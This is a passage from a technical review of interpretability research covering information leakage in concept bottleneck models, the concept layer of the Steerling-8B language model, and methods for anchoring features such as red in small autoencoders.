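Scores that are closer together add a smaller penalty. Using 0.9 and 0.89 adds only 0.0056λ, so the total loss still falls for λ up to about 124. f needs large weights to turn such a small difference into a confident answer, but nothing in the loss rules them out. In principle, then, no finite λ closes this channel.

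Many models make leakage easier still by giving f the logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), instead of the score s. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly identical, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested for this leakage by giving models only one concept each. The joint models predicted the answer far better than a predictor given the concept's true value, while the independent and sequential models did about as well as that predictor.

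Sequential training does not always prevent leakage, however. In an example from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a sequential model with three concepts reached 95.9% accuracy on a synthetic task where guessing would give about 60%. Not all of this improvement came from leakage, because the true concepts also helped predict the answer. But g's scores still varied with an input's position in the data, even though g never received a gradient from the task, and f could learn to use this variation.

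### A concept that turns into the answer

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, observed this in a task where the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. They compared an independently trained hard model, which rounds its concept scores to 0 or 1, with two jointly trained soft models, which pass on the scores as probabilities.

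The hard model's scores for concept 1 were close to 0 or 1 and matched the label, apart from some uncertain cases near 0.5. In the soft model with λ = 1, the scores also varied with concept 2 and with the answer. With λ = 0.01, the scores followed the answer more closely than they followed concept 1.

The gradients may explain this. When an input contains only concept 2, the right answer is "yes". Raising either concept's score makes "yes" more likely, so the task gradient pushes up the score for concept 1 even though that concept is absent. The concept loss pushes it back down with a force proportional to λ. When neither concept is present, both gradients push the score for concept 1 down. The score for concept 1 therefore ends up different for these two kinds of input, even though its label is the same.

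Suppose the scores for concept 1 settle at 0.1 when neither concept is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is, and 0.9 when concept 1 is. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5. If f outputs "yes" whenever this score is above 0.25, every answer is also right, although f does not use concept 2's neuron. But if a person then corrects a score of 0.4 to its true value of 0, the answer changes from a correct "yes" to a wrong "no".

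Accuracy alone therefore cannot detect the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on images of simple 3D scenes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both had 100% concept and task accuracy. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true concepts, the λ = 0.1 model lost no accuracy, while the λ = 0.01 model scored 67 percentage points below what a predictor can achieve with those concepts.

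### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information. I(a; b) is how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(b) is the total uncertainty about b. If cᵢ is the label of concept i and ĉᵢ is its score, the concepts-task leakage of that concept is

max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y))/H(y)).

This is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the score removes beyond what the label removes. Suppose the concepts in the "yes if at least one" task are independent and each is present half the time. The answer then has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The label of concept 1 provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer, while the scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 provide all 0.81, so the leakage is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81 = 0.62.

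Interconcept leakage compares the information that two scores share with the information that their labels share:

max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Across eight datasets, models with more concepts-task leakage lost more accuracy when the researchers supplied the true concepts. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Interconcept leakage was usually a weaker predictor of this loss.

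*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead defines leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the scores add about the answer once all the true concepts are known. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. By either definition, the model with scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 has no leakage, because the two true concepts already determine the answer. Yet an accurate correction can make that model wrong, so a model can pass both tests and still be unsafe to correct. The measure of concepts-task leakage examines one concept at a time, so it misses information that f can use only by combining several scores.

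### What makes leakage worse

Leakage fell as Parisini and colleagues raised λ, but it levelled off above zero, as one would expect if close scores can pass on information with little penalty. Above a λ of about 10, some models stopped learning the task properly. On one dataset, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. Very high values also made leakage rise again on the 3D scenes. As with other structural constraints, λ can be too low or too high, and the useful range differs between datasets and kinds of model.

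Within that range, models that passed on concept scores as logits always leaked more than models that passed them on as probabilities, even at the best λ.

Missing concepts also caused leakage. When the researchers removed enough concepts to cap the best accuracy achievable from true labels at between 66% and 84%, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. At low λ, the models' accuracy barely changed because leaked information made up for the missing concepts.

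Leakage also increased in seven of nine comparisons when f was too simple for the task. If the answer depends on combinations of concepts and f can only compute a weighted sum, training pushes g to compute the combinations itself and encode them in the scores. Designers often choose a weighted sum because its weights are easy to read, but those weights mean little if the scores no longer represent the concepts.

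### Vectors leak more, and hard labels less

A concept embedding model represents each concept with vectors instead of a single score. From the input, it computes a vector vᵢ⁺ for "present", a vector vᵢ⁻ for "absent" and a probability pᵢ that the concept is present. It then gives f the mixture

vᵢ = pᵢvᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)vᵢ⁻.

The concept loss applies only to pᵢ, so the vectors can contain anything about the input as long as the model can still compute pᵢ from them. These models are often nearly as accurate as ordinary networks, and Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage is the main reason. Concept embedding models identified birds about as accurately with up to 90% of the concepts removed. Raising λ made the vectors better at predicting their own concepts, but also more informative about the other concepts.

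These models usually respond well to interventions, but this does not show that each vector represents only its concept. Many of them use interventions during training, sometimes replacing pᵢ with the true label, which selects one of the two vectors. The model can lower its loss by storing more information about the answer in whichever vector the true label will select. Parisini and colleagues found signs of this on two of five datasets. An intervention can then improve the answer by selecting the vector that holds more of this information.

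In a hard model with independent training, g never receives a gradient from the task loss, and rounding removes any difference between 0.9 and 0.6. Rounding alone doesn't prevent leakage. Makonnen and colleagues, citing *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, note that yes-or-no concepts can also leak, though less. If the task loss reaches g, g can learn to mislabel a concept in certain cases, and an f trained on g's predictions can learn what those mistakes imply. An f trained only on true labels can't have learned to use those mistakes, because they weren't in its training data. Even so, g might predict a wing's colour from the background of the photograph.

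### The case for leakage

A hard bottleneck can use only the information in its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this makes strict bottlenecks impractical, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. If a list for classifying animals leaves out scales, for example, a model confined to that list can't reliably recognise reptiles. Models that take their concepts from a language model or another large pretrained model still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that those lists are incomplete too. Since people rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that models need some way to let the missing information through.

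Leakage of this kind can be benign under two conditions. Suppose the model gives f the concept scores ĉ along with additional activations r, which have no labels. The first condition, sufficiency, is that r contains what the input reveals about the answer beyond the concepts:

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).

The second, localisation, is that each concept's contribution to the answer stays in its own score:

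I(y; ĉᵢ | r, other scores) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | other concepts).

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss that trains the model under full intervention. It replaces every concept score with the true label, leaves r alone and measures the errors in the answer:

L_int = average of L_task(f(c, r), y).

With the best possible f, this loss equals H(y | c, r), which is H(y | c) − I(y; r | c). Training cannot change H(y | c), because it depends only on the data. The model can therefore reduce L_int only by putting information about y into r that the concepts lack, which is sufficiency. The formula does not imply localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga suspects that localisation tends to arise because f already receives each true concept in a known place, and using it there is simpler than learning to find a copy in r.

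The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A hybrid model with 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled activations identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. Correcting the hybrid's concept scores improved its answers, but similar hybrids trained without L_int hardly responded to corrections.

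For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in f. The hybrid and the independent model shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two independent models with different random seeds (4.5). A hybrid without L_int shared only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore sees no basis for calling only the independent model interpretable, and argues that critics who say leakage destroys interpretability have not said what evidence would prove them wrong.

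The accuracy results are strong evidence that when the concepts are incomplete, the model needs other information as well. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because the 500 unlabelled activations could together outweigh the top five inputs even if each contributes little. The 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that these activations often determine the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful. Incomplete concepts indeed can't fully explain why an answer is correct. But they can explain why a hard bottleneck gave its answer, even a wrong one, because that answer depends only on the concepts the model displays. A person checking the hybrid's reasoning doesn't have such a complete explanation.

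Critics also worry that leaked information includes shortcuts, such as the background of a photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees but considers this a problem with neural networks in general. Still, bottlenecks made fewer errors than an ordinary network when Koh and colleagues swapped the backgrounds. An unrestricted channel could remove that advantage.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

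L_int trains the model for the case where someone corrects every concept, but a person using a model with a hundred concepts will probably check only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when only some concepts are corrected.

They first proved that benign leakage, as defined by sufficiency and localisation, does not guarantee that corrections help. Their counterexample has one labelled concept c and one unlabelled factor u, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The answer is y = c + bu, where b is a number above 1. The model's prediction of c, ĉ, is wrong with a small probability p. Its unlabelled activation r is 1 when ĉ differs from u and 0 when they agree, so f recovers u by comparing ĉ with r.

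Suppose b = 10 and an input has c = 1 and u = 0, so the right answer is 1. If the model wrongly predicts ĉ = 0, then ĉ and u agree, so r = 0. From ĉ = 0 and r = 0, f calculates that u = 0 and outputs 0, which is wrong by 1. If someone corrects the concept to 1, r stays at 0, so f now calculates that u = 1 and outputs 11, which is wrong by 10.

When p = 0.01, correcting the concept throughout the data raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, even though localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to within 0.08 bits. Increasing b increases the harm without limit.

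This example shows that the two conditions are not enough, but it is a weaker test of L_int. It has only one concept, so correcting that concept is already a full intervention, and L_int would penalise the large error that results. To test L_int, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on the bird photographs with 80 sets of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded the average task loss after each correction.

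Without L_int, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss was above its starting value at some point. The loss is an average over many photographs, so this does not mean that 91.2% of the birds got worse answers. The worst set of partial corrections raised the loss by only 0.0054 on average, though there could still be large errors on a few birds.

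Verghese and colleagues suggest that partial corrections give f combinations of scores and unlabelled activations that were rare or absent in training. This could happen even with a complete list, for example if someone corrects one of two closely related concepts and leaves the other unchanged. Gaps in the list seem to make the problem worse, because sets of concepts that left more about the species unexplained had more harmful orders.

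Their remedy is another loss term, which samples a partly corrected state, corrects one more concept and penalises any increase in the task loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

Gradients from this term do not reach the concept scores, so g cannot reduce the term by changing its predictions. With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4% and the worst increase fell to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. L_mono also worked best with L_int in a simulation with five concepts, where the researchers could test every order. Training can therefore make leakage much less harmful, but about half the orders still made the answers slightly worse at some stage. The corrections were also random, whereas an expert would choose which concepts to check.

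### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual concept loss has a basic flaw. It requires each score to contain its concept but never requires it to exclude anything else. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds that requirement. For each concept j, the model computes a value μⱼ and adds random noise with a variance of 1. The loss is

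L = L_task + λ L_concept + γ Σ ½(μⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All inputs with the same label have the same target, so the model pays for any difference between them, which is exactly what a second message requires. The noise makes close scores hard to tell apart, so the model can no longer use tiny differences that cost almost nothing.

The new penalty is a KL divergence whose average is at least the information, in nats, that the scores contain beyond the labels. Each nat of leaked information can lower a cross-entropy task loss by at most 1. So in principle, when γ is above 1, leakage raises the weighted penalty by more than it lowers the task loss.

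A test on Shapes3D shows how little the ordinary concept loss restricts a model. The models had to name an object's shape, but the labelled concepts were only its size and colour. Guessing among the four shapes would be right about 25% of the time. To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the wall and floor colours from the scores, and calculated how much of the uncertainty about those colours the scores removed beyond what the labels reveal.

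| Model | Uncertainty removed | Correct shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% |
| Concept embedding model | 15.8% | 100% |
| Minimal, low γ | 2.5% | 100% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The ordinary bottleneck classified every shape correctly from scores that were supposed to represent size and colour. The scores also contained information about the viewing angle, which was irrelevant to the answer. With medium or high γ, accuracy fell to about the level achievable from size and colour alone.

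At low γ, the leakage in the table is close to zero, but the model still identified every shape. Size and colour don't reveal the shape, so the scores must have carried information about it. The leakage measure missed this because it tested only for wall and floor colours, so a low value doesn't rule out leakage of other kinds of information.

The results on natural images were more modest. With about half of the bird attribute groups used as concepts, a high γ reduced leakage about the remaining attributes from 3.8% to 2.4%, but it also reduced species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, leakage fell from 18.5% to 17.6%. Even so, minimal models with low or medium γ responded best to corrections on both datasets, especially when only some of the concepts were corrected by hand. Correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck could increase its errors.

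These findings support Espinosa Zarlenga's premise that removing leakage can greatly hurt performance when concepts are missing. They also show why it matters where the missing information goes. A score labelled "size" that also contains the shape misleads readers. If the extra information is in a separate set of unlabelled activations, readers can at least see that the concepts are not the whole explanation. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding such a set in future work.

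Koh and colleagues had warned that a side-channel might also carry information about the labelled concepts, so that correcting a concept's score would not fully correct the model. Kalampalikis and colleagues try to limit this by penalising reliance on the side-channel and fixing in advance which concepts can affect which answers. They also measure how much the predictions depend on the side-channel.

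Designers can check whether a task needs such a channel before they train the full model. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several versions of f, from simple to complex, on the true labels. If even the most flexible version does poorly, the list of concepts is incomplete, and the designer has to choose between lower accuracy and answers that the concepts only partly explain. Designers of concept layers for language models face the same choice, since no list of concepts is likely to cover everything in ordinary text.

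## A concept layer in an eight-billion-parameter language model

Steerling-8B is a language model with a layer of concepts between its last transformer layer and its output. The company Guide Labs trained it from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens and released its weights in February 2026. It appears to be the largest model so far whose developers imposed this kind of structure throughout pretraining. The layer has 33,732 labelled concepts, about 100,000 unlabelled concepts to cover what those leave out, and a residual for whatever remains.

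Most of the evidence about Steerling-8B comes from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the model. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a platform that runs on a version of the model tuned to follow instructions, which the company offers by invitation.

### Labels from other language models

Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an automatic pipeline with three stages:

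1. The language model Mistral Small read 44 million short passages and gave each one about 10 to 15 tags, such as "video-games" or "how-to".
2. An algorithm grouped the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters. Guide Labs discarded incoherent clusters, had Mistral name the others and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts. It then added 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment.
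3. A smaller model learned to predict which concepts a passage contains, and labelled all 11 billion passages in the training text.

Steerling's training treats the smaller model's predictions as true labels, but they are rough. Mistral also rated these predictions, and they averaged 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a weak connection to the passage and 3 a moderate one. When human raters checked the earlier stages, their scores were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

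### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of predicting one token at a time. Its 32 transformer layers produce a hidden state h for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output. The concept layer first rewrites it as

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε,

where

k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σ uⱼUⱼ and ε = h − k̂ − û.

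Here kᵢ is the activation of known concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is a learned direction for that concept. The uⱼ and Uⱼ are the corresponding activations and directions for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels. The residual ε is the part that the concepts do not reproduce. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active on each token.

The output layer is linear, so the score (logit) for a possible token y is a sum:

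ℓ_y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y,

where W_y is the output layer's list of weights for y. Each term is one concept's contribution, and the contributions and the residual add up exactly to the logit.

Training minimises

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep,

with all three λs set to 1. L_LM is the ordinary task loss for filling in masked tokens.

L_concept compares the known concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't show which words express the concept, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

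Pᵢ = 1 − Π(1 − kᵢ,ₜ),

where the product runs over the tokens t in the passage. An activation of 0.1 on each of 20 tokens gives a probability of 0.88. A concept can therefore nearly satisfy its label without picking out the relevant words.

L_rec is the average of ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖², where k̂* is the sum of known concepts computed with the labels in place of the activations. This loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones leave out. L_indep penalises covariance between the entries of k̂ and those of û, so that the known and discovered concepts do not duplicate each other. It does not separate the known concepts from one another.

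These losses still let information beyond the labels leak into the activations. To limit this leakage, Guide Labs replaced k̂ with k̂* at every step early in training, then at half of the steps, and gradually phased this out in a final stage. In a test on a smaller model, reducing the replacements to zero during pretraining left performance unchanged, but the tokens each concept promoted matched its name less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. None of the company's four main interpretability metrics measures leakage directly.

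### Why the contributions always add up

The exact sum is weaker evidence than it sounds, because substituting the definition of ε into the formula for h̄ gives h̄ = h whatever the concepts are. Suppose the known concepts contribute 2 to a token's logit, the discovered ones 5 and the residual 1, for a total of 8. If replacing the concept activations with random numbers changed the first two contributions to −3 and 4, the residual's contribution would become 7, leaving the total and the model's prediction unchanged.

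The residual lets the finished model's predictions bypass its concepts. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described an earlier design without a residual, in which only k̂ + û reached the output. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it. The company kept the residual but used dropout, randomly removing some of it during training, to discourage the model from relying on it.

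To measure how much the concepts matter, Guide Labs uses

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|).

The final model scores 0.876 on average, so the residual's average share is 12.4%. Because the formula uses absolute values, large contributions that cancel can inflate the score. If the known concepts contribute 10, the discovered ones −10 and the residual 3, the score is 0.87, although the residual accounts for the entire logit.

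Removing the residual is a better test. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so k̂ and û together seem to contain most of what the model needs for those tasks.

The company gives no separate figures for k̂ and û, so the share of 0.876 could come mostly from concepts that people defined in advance or mostly from those the model found for itself. L_rec trains the discovered concepts to fill every gap the predefined ones leave. In *simulus shortform*, a forum user compares the layer to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output. The comparison fits the discovered part, except that here the autoencoder trains along with the model. Testing the model with both û and ε removed would show how much it can do with the labelled concepts alone.

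Guide Labs also argues that the layer avoids superposition because each concept has its own direction, but the 33,732 known directions have to overlap because they share only 4,096 dimensions. The 101,196 discovered directions overlap even more, because the company saves memory by building them all from just 256 shared directions. As a result, û can represent only a small part of the hidden state. In the smaller model, this saving lowered the concepts' share from about 0.90 to 0.80, because the residual had to represent what û could not.

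### How much the layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Guide Labs trained next-token and diffusion models of various sizes with and without it. Guide Labs concludes that the reduction is small and stays constant across three orders of magnitude of compute.

The direct comparison covers a much narrower range of training compute. The models without the concept layer had target budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and those with it had budgets of 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap only from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, but there is no matching model without a concept layer to compare it with.

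At the best model size for each budget, the loss fell roughly as a power of compute. A more negative exponent means faster improvement.

| Type of model | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Taken literally, these exponents imply that models with concepts would eventually overtake those without, but Guide Labs thinks the slopes for the concept models are too steep. The smallest models do unusually badly because the fixed list of concepts takes up so much of them, about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model compared with only 4% in Steerling. The results therefore can't establish that the penalty stays fixed up to 8 billion parameters, though they show no sign of it growing. The best evidence for a fixed penalty is the earlier comparison by Ismail and colleagues, where models with and without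 concepts had almost the same learning curves at each of three sizes.

The small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well. The best fit gave 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. This makes it easier to plan a larger concept model, but it doesn't show how the same model would have performed without concepts.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more compute, averaged 57.8%, so Steerling's average was about 11% lower in relative terms. It trailed the best of them, OLMo 2 7B, by nearly 16 percentage points. Steerling beat two of the six, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A final training stage with more mathematics had raised its GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.4%. Without GSM8K, Steerling averages 52.9%, LLaMA2 54.0% and DeepSeek 54.6%.

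This comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful. It doesn't show how much the layer lowers performance, because the peer models used different data and training methods, and their own developers reported most of their scores.

### Interpretability metrics and scale

All four of Guide Labs' interpretability metrics improved with compute in both the next-token and the diffusion models. The company used the small diffusion models to predict Steerling's results.

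| Metric | Better if | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Covariance between known and discovered concepts | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concepts' share of the logits | Higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes (1–5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

These results contradict the expectation that larger models will always bypass such a layer. But the metrics apply only to the concept layer, so they do not show that larger models are easier to understand as a whole. Some of them are also hard to compare across model sizes. For example, halving every number in û would cut the covariance score to a quarter without making the two groups any more independent. The measured share of 0.876 also means that the residual carried 12.4%, about 1.5 times the predicted 8.1%.

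The choice of metric matters too. Ismail and colleagues used a different measure of detection, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a case where the concept is present scores higher than one where it is absent. They found that AUC stayed flat as models grew. Steerling's AUC is 96.2%. If that figure holds among the concepts within a single passage, a concept that is present would still rank below about 1,300 absent ones on average.

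Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effect of the number of parameters, P, from that of the number of training tokens, D, by fitting each metric m to

m = e ± (A_P P^(−α) + A_D D^(−β)).

The constant e is the value the metric approaches with unlimited scale. The exponents α and β measure how quickly the metric approaches e as parameters and data increase. Larger models were better at detecting known concepts and keeping them separate from discovered ones. More data mainly improved the match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes.

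Compute is roughly proportional to P × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade one kind of improvement for the other. Separating the two factors raised the share of variance explained from 0.49–0.75 to 0.62–0.94, though some of this gain may come from having five adjustable constants instead of three. Guide Labs suggests that a larger hidden state has more room for concepts and that more text makes their meanings clearer, but it has not tested this explanation.

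Steerling's own metrics did not improve steadily with more training. In the last third of pretraining, the covariance between known and discovered concepts rose sharply, which had not happened in small tests. By then, training was masking most of the input and relying more on the model's predicted concepts than it had at the start. Guide Labs thinks these two changes together caused both groups of concepts to store overlapping information. Under other structural constraints, too, features have begun to mix again when the pressure to keep them apart weakened. A revised penalty and other changes in the final stage reduced the covariance by 19%.

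### Whether people recognise the concepts

To test whether its concept names mean anything to people, Guide Labs showed nine participants lists of words for a sample of 100 concepts. Each list contained words that are unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. Participants judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent or noisy in 17%.

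For 34 of the concepts, eight participants then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. Names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

This is good evidence that Mistral did not simply invent plausible names for meaningless clusters, but it is about the labelled text, not Steerling. Nobody in the study looked at Steerling's activations or used its explanations to predict what it would do. The only check on the names that involves Steerling's directions is the score of 3.77 in the table, and Mistral, which also wrote the tags and the names, assigned that score.

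The discovered concepts have no names until someone examines them after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the tokens they promote most strongly. One promotes British spellings, another the word "you" in six languages, and another broken Unicode characters. Three quarters of the concepts in the layer therefore depend on post-hoc interpretability, with the same risk of describing only a direction's strongest effects. On a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, the discovered concepts centre around 0.20 to 0.30 and the known ones around 0.35 to 0.45, with substantial overlap. A language model rated the two groups about equally crisp.

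### Before the concept layer

The concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers, and nothing in its design makes the neurons in those layers monosemantic or their circuits small. Guide Labs says it does not claim that humans can understand the whole model.

In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises against it. The leading concepts are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading", which help explain why the answer contains words about finance. But at least the last two would probably be just as active if the model had recommended buying the stock, so they don't explain why the model advised against it. Most of the known concepts are topics like these rather than steps in an argument.

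Guide Labs can also trace an answer back to the words of the prompt, using gradients that pass through all the layers. This shows which words mattered but not what the layers did with them. The training passages that the model links to an answer show even less about the computation, because they have similar representations but may not have caused the answer.

Steering experiments show that the concept directions do not automatically work as controls in earlier layers. Guide Labs added a concept's direction Kᵢ to the hidden state from a chosen layer onwards, and Mistral scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality. The prompting row shows the results when the researchers instead described the concept in the prompt.

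| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after the final stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After pretraining, steering brought more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the text was noticeably worse. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength, which Guide Labs associates with rarer concepts.

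The final stage included training that rewarded the model for activating a concept when its direction was added, and for producing words associated with it. A smaller comparison suggests that this training helped, mainly by improving the quality of the text, without reducing benchmark performance. But because the training taught the model to respond to an outside signal, successful steering doesn't show that earlier layers use the same directions when nobody is steering.

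The forum user simulus raises a related worry, that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the output, since their terms are part of the logit and removing the residual had little effect. But the worry still applies to the earlier layers, where the model works out most of its answer.

Independent evaluations are scarce. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B alongside Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. In Steerling, it replaced predicted concept activations with chosen values. The study concludes that the mechanistic interpretability methods it tested could not correct the models' errors, despite "near-perfect internal representations". It describes Steerling's concepts as medical, although only about 8% of them belong to medicine in Guide Labs'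 classification. Such a failure would not be surprising in Steerling, because changing a concept at the end of the network changes which words the model promotes but leaves the computation in the 32 layers that produced the mistake unchanged.

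## Directing where a network stores a feature

Steerling's concept layer is meant to cover nearly everything the model represents. A designer who cares about only a few features can instead choose where the network stores them and leave the rest to training. The designer can add loss terms that pull the representations of labelled examples towards a chosen place, or leave the loss unchanged and control which weights each example can update.

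### Pulling red to a chosen direction

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested the first approach on colours. Their autoencoders turn a colour's red, green and blue values into a code of four or five numbers, rescale the code to length 1 and rebuild the colour from it. Before training, they chose the direction v = (1, 0, 0, …) for red. If z is the rescaled code and z₁ its first number, the loss adds these terms to the reconstruction error, each with its own weight:

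- Separation is the average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of colours in a batch. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37 and a pair at 0.9 only 0.00003, so the term spreads out codes that nearly coincide and ignores the rest.
- Attraction is 1 − z · v. It applies only to examples labelled "red" and is zero when the code points exactly along v.
- Repulsion applies to every example and needs no labels. One term, z₁², pushes codes out of the first dimension, and another, max(0, −z₁), pushes them away from the direction opposite red.

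The labels were deliberately unreliable. Pure red received its label only 8% of the time, and similar colours sometimes received it too. In a typical run, 83 of 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had the label. But the training set contained only 512 colours, each shown about 188 times, so there was roughly one label for every six colours. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a concept in ordinary text would need.

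The researchers then removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the red component from codes that point towards red, without changing the weights. Deletion permanently sets all the weights into and out of the first dimension to zero. The table shows how much each raised the squared error.

| Colour | Suppression, attraction only | Deletion, attraction only | Deletion, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
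| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, grey | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing red with a random colour would give an average error of 0.33, so deletion removed red completely. Without repulsion, deletion also destroyed cyan. The network had stored cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end of the same axis, as in the toy model where two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Attraction determines where red goes but doesn't keep other features out. Almudévar and colleagues criticised the usual concept loss for the same omission.

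Repulsion solved this problem but made training harder to tune. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights for the terms that worked, so they varied the weights on hand-tuned schedules, with strong repulsion at first to clear the dimension and stronger attraction later. The table shows their best models, selected from 60 trained for each experiment. They measured how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage from removing red. For deletion with repulsion, the R² averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the selected model scored 0.98.

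Colour is an unusually easy test. In an earlier experiment from the same project, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, the other hues formed a wheel around red, although a loss term had already drawn vivid colours onto a plane. According to the post, colours have a simple geometry that language may lack, and it is unknown how much performance larger models would lose. The colour networks reconstructed every colour in the table almost perfectly before the interventions, but they had enough dimensions to do so. A transformer's residual stream might also carry an anchored feature past the chosen layer, a possibility Fraser and Wielopolski have yet to test.

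### Choosing which weights an example can change

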